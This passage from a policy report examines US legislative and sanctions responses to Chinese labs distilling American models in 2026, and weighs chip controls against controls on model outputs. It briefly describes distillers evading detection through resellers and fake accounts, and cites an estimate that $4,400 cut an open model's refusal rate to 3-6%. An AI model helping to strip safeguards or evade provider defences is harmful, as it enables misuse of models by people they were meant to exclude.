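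Sharing information may help companies detect distillation, because a distiller can spread its requests across a developer's own API and several cloud companies that host the same model, so that each company sees only some of them. CNAS points out that Amazon's cloud service promises not to share customers' inputs and outputs with model developers. Companies also worry about antitrust law and the Stored Communications Act, which restricts what they can disclose about their customers. CNAS wants the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission to confirm that firms may exchange limited signals, such as account indicators and coded fingerprints of prompts. But better detection leads only to more bans unless something else makes it harder for banned distillers to start again.

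The main bill is the U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (H.R. 8283). The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by 43 votes to 0 on 22 April. As IAPS describes the amended version, it works in steps:

- The Commerce Department assesses which companies from countries of concern have carried out "model extraction attacks" or run networks of fraudulent accounts for such users.
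- The government publishes a list of them.
- An interagency committee votes on adding them to the Entity List, a trade blacklist.
- The president may freeze their assets and bar Americans from dealing with them.

The bill would also let developers report attacks voluntarily and have the government publish guidance on defences. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) estimates that it would cost $35 million through 2031. The assessments would run annually for three years, which IAPS considers too slow and too short. MiniMax once switched to a new teacher model within a day, so an annual list of campaigns would be long out of date. The list could still support sanctions, because the companies behind the campaigns change less often than the accounts they use.

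Senators from both parties introduced a companion bill, the BLADE Act, in August, according to the Office of Senator Bill Hagerty's *Hagerty, Colleagues Introduce the Blocking Large-Scale Adversarial Distillation Efforts (BLADE) Act* (2026). Both bills concern the extraction of closed American models, so they are not aimed at a Chinese lab that learns from another Chinese lab's open-weight model, even if that model was built with Claude's outputs.

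A smaller bill from October, the AI Cyber Defense Act, would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) write voluntary standards against distillation attacks from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Pat Harrigan, one of its sponsors, said that rivals can stay six to twelve months behind for 5 to 10% of the spending, then speed up if the American market falters (Johnson, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*). NIST would first have to define a distillation attack and distinguish it from the ordinary sharing that open models depend on.

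| Measure | Status as of early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| NSTM-4 | Issued 23 April; names no specific penalties |
| Deterring American AI Model Theft Act | Approved in committee in April; not law |
| BLADE Act | In the Senate Banking Committee since August; not law |
| AI Cyber Defense Act | Announced in October; not law |
| Entity List designations over distillation | None by mid-October, the latest count |

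On 15 November, Hansen (2026), in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, was still urging the government to pass the main bill. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that hasn't passed by then. The executive branch could act without a new law, but in October Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, found that it had not blacklisted any company over distillation or issued a comprehensive policy on the practice.

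### What the Entity List and sanctions would add

American companies need a licence to send controlled goods to a company on the Entity List, and the government usually refuses to grant one. For a lab such as Moonshot, a listing would mainly affect its access to chips, because it could stop the lab from buying Nvidia's H200 under the case-by-case reviews that BIS introduced in January.

A listing would do less to stop distillation. If BIS doesn't count API answers as controlled items, an American provider could legally keep answering a listed lab's requests. The leading providers already refuse such customers, but they get access through false accounts and resellers.

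Zhipu's record is an imperfect test because the company was already on the Entity List, for other reasons, when by Anthropic's account it distilled Claude in the summer of 2026. Zhipu then released GLM-5.3. The listing may have slowed Zhipu by making chips harder to get, but it did not prevent the distillation or the release.

CNAS therefore recommends an executive order under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the law behind most American sanctions. The plan would first impose blocking sanctions on resellers and a narrower ban on providing cloud and AI services to Chinese labs. If the labs continued, the government would block them too, along with companies in which they own half or more.

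Blocking sanctions could hurt a lab in ways that a ban on API access can't. Foreign data centres that need American banks would hesitate to rent it chips, and customers abroad would find it harder to pay for its services. Moonshot depends heavily on rented chips, so it would have a lot to lose. But sanctions would probably come after the lab had collected its data, and they would not remove its published models. The emergency-powers law also exempts "informational materials", an exemption that courts relied on in 2020 to halt orders against TikTok. A sanctioned lab or its customers might argue that weights and model outputs qualify.

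CNAS also supports the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS clear authority over access to controlled technology through cloud services and APIs. BIS could write its November rule on rented chips without this law because the rule attaches a condition to the sale of the chip. A request to a hosted model such as Claude involves no chip sale, so BIS still lacks clear authority over it.

### The talks in Chengdu

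An agreement with Beijing could constrain the labs directly. A US official said that the Chinese side at the July 2026 talks in Chengdu was open to acting against distillation that amounted to intellectual property theft, but made no concrete commitments.

That offer is worth little unless the two governments agree on what counts as theft. By Sokhansanj's reading of American law, training on ordinary answers isn't intellectual property theft, so China could accept the principle and still do nothing about almost all distillation. An agreement against specific conduct, such as using false identities or returning to a service after a ban, would be more useful. China could sign it without conceding that distillation itself is wrong, and Anthropic could check part of China's compliance against its own records.

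Relations since then make early sanctions look less likely. President Trump struck a warm tone towards China when he met President Xi in Shenzhen in November, according to *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. The administration was considering making American companies disclose their use of Chinese models, partly because this would avoid new restrictions that might anger industry or Beijing.

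### Restricting Chinese models at home

Kimi K3's release also revived calls to restrict Chinese open-weight models inside the United States. Fedasiuk wrote in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* (2026) that the release had compressed a year of unresolved debate into one news cycle. Technology companies opposed restrictions in a joint statement. In September, Congress was advancing a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI* (2026).

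The Republican chairs of the House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026) make the fullest case for restrictions in a report of 20 November. They compare Chinese models to Huawei and ZTE equipment, which small American carriers bought because it was cheap and worked. Congress later funded a $5 billion programme to remove it. Models could be harder to trace than the equipment, because a company can download one, alter it, rename it and build it into another product.

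Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) reports that Airbnb uses versions of Alibaba's Qwen, on servers in the United States, for an assistant that handles about 80,000 customer interactions a day. DoorDash had made more than trivial use of 25 families of Chinese models. It told the committees that it could replace most of them almost immediately, but that replacing one built into a larger system might take up to six months.

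The chairs want to bar Chinese models from federal systems, federal contract work and high-risk functions in critical infrastructure, with a narrow waiver process for the federal ban. They also want a standard for recording where a model came from (Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*). No general ban on Chinese open-weight models was in force when the chairs made these recommendations.

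Rules that bar American users from a model don't delay anyone else's access to it. There are still reasonable arguments for such rules, based on the safety and independence of those users. A model might produce insecure code under some conditions, and a company that depends on one supplier may pay more later. Some newer Chinese licences already require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms.

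The chairs point to public reports that an attacker breached several South Korean financial institutions in late September and early October with a Chinese hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. An American procurement rule would not have stopped that attacker from using the model, and it would not restore a model's removed safeguards. Bot Mutiny cites an estimate that $4,400 was enough to cut the refusal rate of Zhipu's newest open-weight model from about 95% to between 3 and 6%.

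A domestic ban could in theory slow future models by depriving Chinese labs of income, but the effect is likely to be small while the weights are free. For instance, Airbnb and DoorDash had never paid a Chinese developer, so the labs would lose influence and feedback more than money. New licence terms could increase the income lost to a ban, but the labs would keep their customers in the rest of the world.

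Building an American alternative could shorten the delay. The chairs want the government to give American open-weight developers access to federal computing resources. If one of them then published a model as strong as the best Chinese ones, American companies could stop using Qwen and Kimi, but Chinese labs and criminals could download the new model too. Chip controls would also no longer postpone the next open release, because its developer would have plenty of chips. The policy makes sense for competing with China, but it works against delay unless the developer withholds dangerous capabilities.

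By contrast, Beijing could lengthen the delay considerably. The chairs mention reports that Beijing has considered restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models. If Chinese labs stopped publishing their best weights as a result, everyone outside China who relies on downloads would wait longer, including defenders and many American companies.

### The dispute over stronger action

CNAS and IAPS want the government to act now. They argue that distillation undermines chip controls and that companies can't solve the problem alone because no single company sees enough of it. CNAS says the existing evidence is enough to justify action, even though outsiders can't measure exactly how much distillation helps. It also warns that once a Chinese lab has absorbed a capability and published its model, other Chinese labs can distil from that model freely.

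Nathan Lambert, whose work on Olmo relied partly on distillation, warns that a broad response would damage ordinary research and open models. Sokhansanj raises a related concern about competition. American labs trained their models on other people's writing and used published research, and new rights over their models' answers would let the labs stop others from learning from those answers while they kept learning from everyone else's work.

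The proposals are narrower than these warnings might suggest. Both distillation bills are about foreign adversaries, and CNAS limits its definition to unauthorised access on behalf of such adversaries. The proposals are not aimed at an American university that fine-tunes a model on answers it has paid for. Even so, Maldonado (2026), in *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law*, supports the House bill as a starting point but says it needs changes to avoid discouraging legitimate research.

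A more disputed proposal, from IAPS, would amend the House bill so that foreign companies the government has identified count as having taken part in significant trade secret theft, which would make it easier to sanction them under another law. Sokhansanj fears that treating distillation as trade secret theft would eventually spread into private lawsuits. This wouldn't happen automatically, because the amendment applies only to the identified companies. But the bill already allows blocking sanctions without the amendment, so the extra power seems too small to justify the legal risk, especially as prosecutors can already charge people who extract hidden reasoning if the facts support it.

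Rules against Chinese models could harm American open models more than the distillation bills could. A federal ban would need a standard for deciding which models count as Chinese. If the standard covered anything derived from a Chinese model, the ban could exclude Nemotron, which Nvidia largely distilled from such models, even though the House chairs want agencies to buy American alternatives. If it covered only models that a Chinese company trained, a developer could avoid the ban by training a new model on a Chinese model's outputs.

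Sokhansanj proposes that CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, study how much distillation adds to dangerous capabilities before Congress goes further. Sokhansanj favours restraint partly because DeepSeek had some of China's best models despite extracting little from Claude. Anthropic has since reported that DeepSeek extracted far more, so that reason no longer holds. The effect of distillation is still uncertain, but OpenAI's experiments show that developers can measure parts of it without repeating a full training run. The government could commission more such work while it shares information and prosecutes fraud, neither of which depends on the results.

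### Are chips easier to restrict than outputs?

Lambert argues that chips are easier to restrict than model outputs. The 20,000 chips that Moonshot reportedly used for K3 would fill 2,500 servers, which need a building, a large power supply and a supplier. By contrast, the highest estimate of what MiniMax and Moonshot together extracted from Claude by February is 400 billion tokens. At about four bytes per token, that is 1.6 terabytes, which fits on one hard drive.

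The trade in access to American models also supports the claim. CNAS describes "transfer stations", businesses that resell access to models that their makers don't offer in China. They route requests through servers in places such as Hong Kong and Singapore, and mix a distiller's requests with ordinary coding and translation requests. The top reseller of Claude access had made over 50,000 sales. Another reseller, CloseAI, lists the cost of banned accounts among its regular business expenses.

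Smuggling and renting data centres abroad also get around the chip controls. IAPS cites a report that DeepSeek trained its V4 model in China on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the controls were meant to keep out. Governments have had since 2022 to close these gaps, but the rule on rented chips came only in November 2026.

By the companies' own measurements, the defences that OpenAI and Anthropic introduced in 2026 restricted outputs more successfully than Lambert's argument implies. Anthropic's June suspension also removed two models from sale within weeks, and no government can recall a chip that quickly. A provider can easily restrict a model's outputs by turning everybody away, but it is hard to serve millions of customers while excluding a few who lie about who they are.

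A leak of model outputs does more damage than a leak of chips, because labs can copy a dataset as often as they like or pass on its benefits by publishing a model trained on it. A smuggled chip adds only one chip's computing power, which labs using it at the same time have to share. Chip controls that are 90% effective leave a rival with a tenth of the chips it would otherwise have, but a lab collecting outputs at DeepSeek's July pace could have a useful dataset within days even if defences blocked 90% of its extraction.

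The delays reported at Zhipu and Moonshot weakly support the same conclusion, because the comparison is between partial restrictions on outputs and a complete loss of foreign chips.

Lambert's claim therefore holds for a government that wants to slow the training of large new models in China, because chips are easier to count and even imperfect controls on them reduce what a lab can do. The claim is weaker for a new capability that only one or two companies offer. Those companies can protect it for a few months by limiting who uses the model, while a change in chip policy would take much longer to have any effect. Once any lab publishes a comparable model, restrictions on outputs no longer keep the capability from anyone, and chip controls limit only how much people can do with it.
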